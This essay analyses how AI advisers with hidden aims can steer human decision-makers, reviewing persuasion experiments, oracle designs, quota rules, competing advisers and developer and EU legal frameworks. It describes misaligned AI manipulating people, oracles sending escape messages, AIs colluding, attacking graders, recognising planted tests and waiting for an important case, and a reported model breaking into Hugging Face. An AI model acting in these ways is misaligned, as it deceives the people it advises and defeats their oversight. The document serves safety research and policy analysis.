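Few people suspected the AI of having an aim of its own. Sabour and colleagues asked shoppers for their impressions, and signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by 13% of those who had talked to the version with a hidden aim and 29% of those who had talked to the version with tactics. Most still called the AI helpful (87% and 79%). The tactics may have made the AI's aim easier to notice, but they did not make the AI more successful. In the emotional situations, at most 10% of participants mentioned such signs with any version.

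People may also be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI, since Tomaino found that they argue back less. But those conversations were about matters of opinion, and people might argue harder over a choice that could harm them. Reduced arguing is also unlikely to explain all of Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz, because nobody had told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

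None of these experiments tested professionals making decisions in their own field, where expertise and accountability may make them harder to mislead. But relying on an AI every day may weaken a professional's independent judgement. Shaw and Nave cite research which found that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI's recommendations during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosis without it.

### How does advising compare with acting?

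None of these experiments let the AI make the choice itself, so we estimated the steering ratios below by assuming that an AI making the choice would always have got its preferred outcome. For the experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues, we used the version in which the AI had a hidden aim but was not told to use manipulative tactics.

| What the AI wanted | Compared with | Outcome without the AI's influence | Outcome with its advice | Steering ratio |
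|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful purchase | A neutral AI | 51.6% | 85.1% | 0.69 |
| A harmful response to an emotional problem | A neutral AI | 34.2% | 63.0% | 0.44 |
| A switch to the other fund | Slanted cards | 35.2% | 62.3% | 0.42 |
| A switch of sides on a policy | Slanted cards | 31.5% | 45.7% | 0.21 |
| A donation to a political cause | Slanted cards | 12.1% | 14.6% | 0.03 |
| A switch to the other supplement | Slanted cards | 46.3% | 40.7% | −0.10 |
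| A wrong quiz answer (Claude) | Working alone | 29.8% | 44.9% | 0.22 |
| A wrong quiz answer (DeepSeek) | Working alone | 24.7% | 42.2% | 0.23 |
| A wrong puzzle answer | Working alone | 54.2% | 68.5% | 0.31 |

The first two ratios are probably higher than they would be against no adviser at all, because the neutral AI steered some people towards the best option. The ratios measured against the cards are probably too low, because the cards pushed people in the same direction as the AI. The puzzle ratio also includes the many puzzles on which people never consulted the AI. In the second puzzle experiment, the ratio was about 0.57 among people who had no time limit and consulted the AI at least twice, but people who choose to consult an AI may be worse at puzzles to begin with.

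The quiz also allows a rough estimate of the advisory margin. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people got 55.1% right. They would have got none right if Claude had answered for them, so making the final decision themselves raised their score by 55.1 percentage points. When Claude argued for the right answer, people got 82.4% right. Letting Claude answer would have given them 100%, so making the decision themselves lowered their score by 17.6 points.

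Suppose an AI argues for the right answer with probability *q* and people respond to it as they did to Claude. We calculate that people would be most accurate working alone if *q* is below about 0.55, taking the AI's advice if *q* is between about 0.55 and 0.76, and letting the AI answer for them if *q* is higher. This treats every mistake as equally bad. If a few wrong answers could be disastrous, people would need a higher *q* before letting the AI answer. The calculation also assumes that people's trust in the AI stays the same, but it would probably change as they learned how often the AI was right.

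An AI may also reach more people as an adviser than as an agent. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas. Participants then said which adviser, if any, they would consult about a new task, let draft a message, or let act for them. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting.

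Those choices were hypothetical, and the study did not measure what happened to people who used the advisers. As an illustration, suppose 88 people in 100 would consult an AI and 62 would let it act for them. At the highest steering ratio in the table, 0.69, the AI would gain as much from advising 88 people as from acting for about 61. Because more people would consult the AI than let it act, leaving the final decision to them would barely reduce its total gain.

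When participants chose which adviser to ask about a dilemma, their most common choice, at 40%, was one that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. For example, it might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion because the extra money would support the children. The study does not show that people would follow such advice, but an adviser with a hidden aim could use the same approach to get people to listen.

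A direct test would randomly assign people to decide alone, decide with an AI's advice or let the AI decide, keeping the AI, its aim and the cases the same. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) used part of this design, with AI agents in place of people. The agents did tasks such as picking the best deal among online listings, with no advice, honest advice or malicious advice. Malicious advice reduced their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. A version with people would need to add a group for whom the adviser decides.

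The experiment would also need honest and misaligned versions of the AI in both roles, with participants knowing only the chance of getting each. The researchers would have to record the participants' losses as well as the AI's gains. Participants should be able to wait or ask someone else, as an official often can. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger models would show whether the steering ratio rises with capability. Researchers cannot ethically let an AI seriously harm participants, so even a well-designed experiment would provide little direct evidence about the decisions where a bad recommendation matters most.

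## What can stop the protection from shrinking?

Since nobody can run the experiments that matter most, an office has to rely largely on reasoning to choose its safeguards. It can limit what the AI may say, remove the AI's incentive to steer the decision, decide in advance how to respond to its advice, consult several AIs, or collect information that the AI neither supplies nor sees.

### A short list of answers

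In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs for an AI that can only answer questions. They assumed that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to get free, and that at least one message would make its users release it. One of the designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, has to pick its answer from a list that its users have drawn up and checked, so it cannot send that message.

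An answer of *k* bits can select one of 2^*k* outcomes. Five bits allow 32, ten allow 1,024 and twenty allow about a million. Suppose an official spends ten minutes on each possible answer, working out what she would do if she received it and whether that could be a disaster. Checking all the answers would take her a little over five hours for five bits, about a month of full-time work for ten, and about 87 years for twenty.

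A longer list is also more likely to include a harmful option that she missed, and a hostile AI that knows more than she does will pick that option. If she misses one harmful option for every 1,000 options she lists, a list of 32 has about a 3% chance of containing at least one, and a list of 1,024 has a 64% chance.

A short list takes away the AI's advantage in volume. In the experiments with debaters, limiting the AI to roughly human speed and length erased its lead. A short list also leaves no room for 17 copies of one test, or for a story that explains away the facts.

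Limiting how much the adviser can say helps much less with a yes-or-no approval, where the recommendation is already only one bit. The prosecutor got his 60 convictions with one bit per defendant, and a moderately biased adviser can get everything it wants with a bare recommendation.

Short answers also add up, since ten yes-or-no answers carry as much information as one ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the AI's reward to be episodic, meaning that the AI tries to maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

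The AI can also earn its reward by giving an answer that comes true because people read it and act on it. If it names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy that share and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where reading the answer does not change which answer is best. For example, a funder choosing a research project could pay for the one the AI names and another picked at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice did.

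With this safeguard, the official gives up explanations and follow-up questions, which she may need to evaluate a proposal herself. The number of outcomes the AI can select does not grow as it becomes more capable. But the shortest message that could do harm may get shorter, and the AI's users can only estimate its length.

### An AI that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, tries to remove the motive for steering. Every so often, at random, the system hides the AI's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automated grader then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the AI for accuracy. The rest of the time, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do its users read the answer. If *F* is the quantity they asked about, *o* is the AI's answer, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise,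 one suitable reward is

−*I* × (*F* − *o*)².

The answer affects the reward only if nobody reads it. The AI therefore does best to report what it expects *F* to be in a world where its answer stays hidden, and it gains nothing by persuading a reader. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram of causes and effects. Events in the actual world don't affect the AI's reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence them.

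Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 on its own earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, the profit the company would have earned if nobody had seen the prediction. By our calculation, an AI rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people see would instead predict 10.5, and the prediction would come true.

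Its answer was wrong about the world in which people read it, but sometimes the user wants that. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes to make the predictions false by acting on them.

The design requires more when it is used for approvals. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment whenever an erasure happens, or the AI's answer can't be graded. An official would therefore have to approve some proposals without advice, including bad ones. She also could not put the question to a second AI after an erasure, because the first AI would then be predicting a world in which she reads the second one's answer. With erasures 1% of the time, the AI would learn from one question in every 100. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in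 the imagined world the AI uses for planning.

When Armstrong announced the design in a forum post, *Oracle paper*, a reader asked why the AI would not answer every question with an escape message and wait for someone to read it. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the message, and that an AI with an episodic reward has no incentive to influence what happens afterwards. The reader objected that this just assumes the AI will "play nice". Armstrong answered that the designers give the AI its reward, so in theory they can make it episodic.

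That answer leaves out the most important case here, in which the AI has aims its designers did not intend. An AI trained on episodic rewards can still pursue a different goal. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that an oracle that takes no account of the consequences of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make one more likely through training.

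Some objections apply even if the AI wants only its reward. One commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that the AI might treat its own answer as evidence about other AIs. It might reason that if it sends an escape message, similar AIs probably sent one earlier, and one of them may be about to set it free. A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* worried that the AI might want to help the near-identical copies that will face the same question later. Others replied that an AI concerned only with what its own answer causes in the current episode would not reason in either of these ways. Another commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that the design only moves the difficulty to the automated grader, which now has to withstand a superintelligence.

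*Contest*, in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle, produced a further objection. One entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict the message its users would write a week later to their past selves, but also saw the flaw. A hostile AI could arise in the world where nobody read the answer and write that message itself. Even a perfectly honest oracle would then deliver it, so asking for a single number is safer than asking for text.

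If an AI has the aim its developers intended, making it more capable does not give it a reason to steer the human's decision. But a more capable AI is better able to attack the grader, and it can do more harm if its developers failed to give it that aim.

### Deciding how to respond before hearing the advice

The next safeguard changes what the AI can gain by pursuing its aims, without changing the aims themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge waits for the evidence and then makes the best decision she can, and the prosecutor takes advantage of this. Suppose she announces, before he designs his investigation, that she will acquit everyone unless the investigation reveals the truth in every case. He now gets 30 convictions per 100 defendants if he complies and none if he doesn't, so he complies, and she reaches 100 correct verdicts instead of 70. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes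 a similar strategy, in which the decider ignores the adviser unless its way of reporting gives her a payoff at least as high as its own.

In *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026) call the judge's threat a "shoot-the-agent" rule and show that it can backfire if she doesn't know what evidence the adviser can produce. If the best available investigation incriminates 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, relying on it could give her 90 correct verdicts out of 100. But it doesn't meet her standard, so she acquits everyone and gets 70 right.

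One proposed safeguard is a quota. The decider fixes in advance how often she will take each action, and uses the evidence only to decide which cases get which action. If the decisions are about whether to convict, an adviser that favors convictions cannot increase their number. If it also has even a slight preference for convicting the right people, it does best by giving her the most useful evidence it has.

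Bergemann and colleagues prove a guarantee for advisers of this kind, whose aim is the decider's own aim plus a liking or dislike for particular actions. The liking can be of any size and in any direction. The decider knows neither what it is nor what evidence the adviser could supply. Her regret is

(the most she could have got if she had known both) − (what her rule gets her).

According to the theorem, a quota rule minimizes the largest possible regret among all the rules she could commit to. Any rule that lets the number of convictions vary with the evidence gives a sufficiently biased adviser a reason to choose worse evidence.

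For the judge, we calculate that the best quota is about 22.5 convictions per 100. With this quota, her regret is at most 9 correct verdicts per 100, compared with as many as 30 if she simply reacts to whatever evidence she gets. If the adviser can reveal everything, the quota lowers her correct verdicts from 100 to 92.5, because she convicts only 22.5 of the 30 guilty. If the adviser has no evidence, she convicts 22.5 people at random, and her correct verdicts fall from 70 to 61. No court could use such a quota, but an office that funds a fixed number of projects every year does something similar.

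Bergemann and colleagues apply the result to AI. Training can reward a model for agreeable or approving answers regardless of the facts. A user can neutralise that bias, without knowing how strong it is, by deciding beforehand to approve, say, 5% of flagged transactions.

The quota helps much less if the adviser wants the wrong cases approved. If the adviser's aims can depend on the facts in any way, the best quota is the one that suits the least informative evidence the adviser might offer. For the judge, that could be no evidence, so she would acquit everyone and gain nothing from the adviser. The original prosecutor is a borderline case. He cares only about the number of convictions, so under a quota he has no reason either to mislead her or to help her.

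Precommitting to a rule does not always help the decider. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) describes earlier models by Glazer and Rubinstein in which she gains nothing from it. In those models the adviser makes claims or shows existing evidence, whereas the prosecutor chooses what to investigate after hearing the judge's rule.

Under a quota on approvals, an AI can't get more cases approved by becoming more persuasive. The prosecutor's steering ratio stays at 0.225 no matter how good his tests become. But the AI can still influence which cases fill the quota and try to persuade the official to raise it, so someone the AI doesn't advise should set the quota.

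### Several advisers with different biases

An official may be able to offset one AI's bias by consulting others with different biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI aims to help patients get better but also favours its sponsor's drug. No single AI is well aligned with the doctor, but if every company sponsors one, the average of their aims matches the doctor's.

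In general, let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the payoff to AI number *i* when the user takes action *a* and the facts are *y*, and let *u*(*a*, *y*) be her own payoff. The condition is that there are weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

The user does not need to know the weights. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to her best action, then in any Nash equilibrium (where no AI gains by changing its behaviour alone) she gets at least what that AI would give her, minus 2ε. If she instead tries all the AIs and then uses only the best one, her result is guaranteed to be within 2ε of what an aligned AI could achieve for her, even if an aligned AI could not lead her to her best action.

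To prove this when ε is zero, suppose she is getting less than an aligned AI would give her. Any of the AIs could start behaving like an aligned one, and the outcome would be the same whichever of them did. In equilibrium none of them gains by switching, so the new outcome is no better by the weighted average of their aims. That average is her own aim, so she would not gain either, which contradicts the assumption that she was getting less.

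Opposite biases are not enough to protect the decision-maker if the advisers take no account of each other. In one of Collina and colleagues' examples, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's and defence lawyer's aims add up exactly to the judge's. The judge convicts by default, so the prosecutor, who ignores the defence, provides no evidence. The defence provides evidence that clears all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones. The judge hears both sides and still gets a third of the verdicts wrong. If the two advisers competed, the prosecutor would have a reason to expose the guilty defendants whom the defence clears.

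Biases that all the AIs share do not cancel out. Suppose an official gains 1 from approving a good proposal and loses 1 from approving a bad one, and every AI she consults has her aims plus a bonus of 0.1 for each approval. Any weighted average of the AIs' aims includes the same bonus. We calculate that ε is then 0.05, so her guarantee falls by 0.1 per proposal, and consulting ten more such AIs does not restore it. In the earlier example with 40 good proposals in 100, perfect advice was worth 0.4 per proposal, so with a shared bonus of 0.4 she would be guaranteed no more than she gets by refusing everything.

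Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for the user's values but make independent errors. For a yes-or-no decision about a proposal that is either good or bad, with payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula requires 254 AIs for 95% confidence that ε is at most 0.1. Developers who use similar data and methods may make similar errors, in which case no number of AIs is enough.

Their experiments give more encouraging results on how many AIs are needed. They rewrote one prompt 100 ways to produce 100 slightly different raters of moral scenarios. The best weighted mix had about half the error of the best single rater, and about a quarter for film ratings. But they fitted the weights to known answers, so the results show that a good mix exists but provide little evidence on whether real AIs would compete as the theory requires. The theory also needs a user who understands how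 each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from everything they tell her.

The guarantee does not cover collusion, because an equilibrium means only that no AI can gain by acting alone. If the average of the AIs' aims is exactly the user's, any joint plan that leaves her worse off also leaves at least one of them worse off, so the others would have to compensate it. AIs that share a goal can collude without compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine users who consider five-bit messages safe but want a ten-bit answer, and ask two oracles for half each. If both oracles want to be released, each can supply half of a dangerous message. The users can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they ask for the second, but only if they can check the first half by itself.

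### Information the AI never touches

The safeguards so far all depend on something about the AI, such as its aims or the evidence it can produce. A decider who has her own information depends less on the AI. Suppose the judge has a source that reveals the truth in a random half of cases, and the prosecutor cannot tell which half. By our calculation, his best investigation is still the one that incriminates 60 defendants in 100, because in the other half of cases she is as hard to convince as before. He gets 45 convictions, and she reaches 85 correct verdicts, the same number she would have reached without him, so his evidence still benefits only him. But her minimum number of correct verdicts has risen from 70 to 85, and no improvement in his tests can lower it. If her source reveals the truth in a share *E* of cases, the minimum is 70 + 30*E*.

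She can also use her own information to learn how the AI behaves. The official in the first example needed to know *b*, the rate at which her adviser recommends bad proposals. She could mix 20 proposals she already knows are bad with the real ones. An AI that recommends 15% of bad proposals would recommend about three of them, and one that recommends 40% would recommend about eight. If she raises the alarm when the AI recommends seven or more, she catches the more biased AI 75% of the time and wrongly suspects the less biased one about 2% of the time.

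Planting proposals works only while the AI cannot tell them from real ones, which becomes harder to ensure as it gets better at noticing details. This method also cannot expose an AI that behaves well on ordinary proposals while waiting for an important one.

An independent source does not protect a decider who cannot tell which of her other sources are independent. Suppose the judge who neglects correlation gets a genuine test result that is five times as likely if the defendant is innocent as if he is guilty. The prosecutor then needs 48 copies of his nearly worthless test to convince her, instead of 17. She has to know that the copies have one origin, and for that she needs a record, not written by the AI, of where each report came from.

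An official can use independent information without giving up any useful advice, but somebody has to gather that information, and an office usually buys an AI adviser to avoid that work. The safeguard also weakens whenever the office lets the AI take over another source, such as the site visits, the case notes or the colleague's second opinion, even if the AI becomes no more persuasive.

Apart from the counterfactual oracle, these safeguards leave the AI's aims as they are and limit what it can achieve by pursuing them.

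| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it assumes | Cost in useful advice | As the AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of answers | Long arguments, repetition, invented explanations | Every listed answer is safe, and the AI cares only about the current one | No reasons or follow-up questions | The count of outcomes holds, but shorter messages may become dangerous |
| Counterfactual oracle | The motive to influence the reader | Training produces the intended aim, and the grader is secure | Answers describe a world where nobody read them, and some decisions go without advice | Holds if the aim is right, but the grader becomes easier to attack |
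| Quota fixed in advance | Pressure for more approvals | The AI shares the decider's aims apart from a liking for certain actions | Too many or too few approvals when the evidence is unusual | Holds for the number of approvals, but not for which cases fill it |
| Competing advisers | Biases that differ between AIs | Their aims average out to the decider's, and they do not collude | Little, if the condition holds | Holds unless the AIs share biases or learn to coordinate |
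| Independent information | Control over what the decider knows | The AI has not shaped or seen it | None, but it takes staff time | Weakens as the AI takes over more sources and learns to recognise tests |

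## How do AI developers and the law treat advice that shapes decisions?

The office that uses the AI decides whether to adopt most of these safeguards. The company that builds the model can act earlier by testing, before release, how well the model steers people. Lawmakers can ban some kinds of influence or set conditions for human review. When an AI only gives advice, it matters whether such rules accept a person's signature as enough protection or require evidence that she can disagree with the AI and sometimes does.

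### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches it if, over its interactions with people in certain high-stakes settings, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior", and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

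The definition concerns what people do after talking to the model, and it makes no exception for when a person makes the final decision. It could in principle cover an official who signs what the model recommends.

Google DeepMind classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone uses the model to cause harm. But a misaligned adviser may manipulate people without anyone directing it to. The company has a separate threshold for misaligned models, based on whether a model can discover and use details of its situation and get around basic oversight. An adviser doesn't need to get around oversight if the overseer reads its recommendation and agrees. When a model reaches that threshold, the company may consider any of its capabilities in assessing the risk, including persuasion, but persuasiveness alone does not trigger the assessment.

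Classifying manipulation as misuse also affects how Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model. A model that reaches the manipulation level can still go on sale if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable and supports that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The company may consider whether a rival's model with weaker safeguards is already public, in which case releasing its own adds little risk. That reasoning works for a fraudster, who could use the rival's model instead, but it works less well for a misaligned adviser, because an office that installs this model gets this model's advice whatever else is on the market. Google DeepMind leaves this factor out of its list for misaligned models, but that list does not apply to manipulation. The misuse review also covers only models released outside the company, so it would not apply to one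 that advises Google's own managers.

The company bases its tests of new models on its experiments on manipulation, which found larger effects on beliefs than on behaviour. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor fits neither description, because his evidence is genuine and the judge reasons perfectly, yet the prosecutor gets all the benefit. Testers who counted only manipulative tactics would find none in his case, but King explains that the company also measures whether the AI changes people's minds, which would reveal the prosecutor's influence.

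### What OpenAI dropped and what it kept

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a major risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, dates from December 2023 and listed persuasion as a tracked risk alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. At the highest level of persuasion risk, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to the danger an AI adviser poses.

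OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list of capabilities the company tracks. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, without specifying which ones it failed, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

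Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks it studies but does not yet track.

Under the criteria, OpenAI has a better case for dropping election campaigns than for dropping advisers, because an official may act on advice at once and be unable to reverse her decision. OpenAI's replacement measures also deal mainly with people who use AI to manipulate others, and do less about a model that steers its own user.

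The framework still covers some of the danger under other names. One research category, long-range autonomy, includes the ability to deceive people into helping with an attack. Another, undermining safeguards, includes deception and collusion with the AI systems that monitor a model. OpenAI also lists claims it might rely on to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. In the right-hand column of this table, we assess how well each claim would hold for a model that only gives advice.

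| Claim about the model | If the model only advises |
|---|---|
| It cannot carry out tasks on its own | It does not need to, because the decider carries them out |
| It reliably applies human values and shows little sign of deception | This would protect her, but a patient misaligned adviser might show no signs either |
| It follows instructions that rule out harm | This would protect her if the instructions covered misleading advice and it obeyed them |
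| Oversight by people and AIs detects and prevents harm | This depends on how often they recognise a bad recommendation |
| It has no access to output channels through which it could cause harm | Its recommendation is an output channel |

The first and last claims come closest to treating an advisory role as a safeguard, and they are the weakest here. OpenAI plans to require evidence for such claims by choosing, for each safeguard, a measure of how well it works and a standard it must meet. For advice-only deployment, a suitable measure would be the share of harmful recommendations that reviewers reject when the model is trying to get them approved. A company that does not track persuasion has less reason to collect that figure.

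Harmful manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework defines three levels of risk for each of the other risks it covers (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), but none for manipulation. OpenAI considers manipulation "best addressed" mainly by monitoring models after release rather than testing them beforehand.

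Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. One of its benchmarks for severe harm is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. Bad advice could do as much damage without any such incident. If a widely used adviser cost 10,000 offices $200,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but each office would see only its own loss.

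The loss-of-control levels are more relevant to an adviser. OpenAI's example for the second level is a model that can insert subtle flaws into software without expert reviewers catching them. A test for this ability also estimates the chance that the reviewer can evaluate what she is approving, which is *E* in Aghion and Tirole's terms. A similar test could use policy briefs or procurement recommendations instead of software.

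Relying on monitoring after release also has a weakness, because developers may not monitor for abilities they underestimate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that doesn't test how persuasive a model is could similarly underestimate the influence of its advice and fail to monitor it.

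Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was responding to the break-in and to the discovery that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, neither of which concerned persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level, and it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

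OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the company's warning that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should instead point out overlooked consequences and let the user decide. It should also flag its disagreements, and must not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An AI adviser would arguably break that last rule if it persuaded an official to do something the adviser itself was forbidden to do.

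These rules describe how a good adviser behaves, but they cannot show that a particular model follows them. Even a model that obeyed them would have to choose which overlooked consequences to mention, and that choice is how a misaligned adviser steers a rational decider.

### Manipulation under EU law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts manipulation by AI even when a person makes the final decision. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The system must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can fall on someone else, so the ban could cover a system that deceives an official into deporting the wrong person.

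The ban applies if distortion is either the aim or the effect, and under the Act's recitals nobody has to have intended the harm. But it still requires a manipulative technique. An adviser that lied about a product's fees would be much easier to bring under Article 5 than one that presented only accurate, relevant facts but chose them to favour one side. It could be hard to tell whether the ban covers a system like Sabour and colleagues' shopping assistant, which seldom made anything up.

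Developers can sign the broader General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, and its definition includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations. Such decision-makers could include an official who approves visas or weapons purchases. OpenAI's document serves as the company's public summary under the Code, but its examples cover only large populations.

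Developers following the Code have to examine how a model could affect people's beliefs and behaviour, and they cannot assume that the risk is low because a person makes the final choice. But they can choose much of the method themselves, and their approaches can differ widely. Google DeepMind, for example, has an exploratory threshold for this risk, while OpenAI has none.

### What counts as human oversight?

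Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending, public benefits and migration as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, especially when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers.

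Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles require much more than a formal sign-off, but they focus on whether the reviewer is able to disagree. They set no minimum share of bad recommendations that the reviewer must catch, and a reviewer who understands automation bias may still be unable to tell which recommendation is wrong.

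The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of false matches would both miss only 9% if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% if they made the same mistakes because both trusted the system's confidence score.

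An advisory system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, and so escapes these duties, if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Human approval alone does not qualify a system for this exemption, whereas the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Froude, treats human review as enough.

A developer can still claim the exemption for a system that only performs a preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The recitals give indexing and searching files as examples. An AI that selects which 20 pages of a 2,000-page file an official reads is choosing her evidence, though the exemption treats preparation as less influential than recommendation. If that selection changed her decision, the system would have influenced the outcome and should not qualify. The official would struggle to notice the influence because she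 would not know what was on the other pages.

### When a recommendation becomes the decision

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered whether a recommendation can count as a decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its score, the agency gave only a general outline, saying the details were a trade secret.

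The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

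The court was concerned that applicants would otherwise be left unprotected, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan while the score had real authority. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to depending on whether people actually disagree with the advice, rather than on whether they are allowed to.

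The judgment gives only limited protection against misaligned advisers. It applies to decisions about individuals that use their personal data, so it would not cover an AI that advised a minister on a budget. It also leaves open how much reliance is too much, and a court might not be able to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by counting how often each overrules the AI. If an AI gives the right recommendation in 98 cases out of 100, a perfect reviewer overrules it twice. A careless reviewer who rejects two recommendations at random overrules it just as often, but has only a 2% chance of catching any given error.

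When the GDPR permits an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention. But in Dworczak and Smolin's model of yes-or-no decisions, a rational official who trusts her adviser enough and has no information of her own follows every recommendation. A second official with the same trust and the same file would do the same, so she would add protection only if she had evidence the first lacked.
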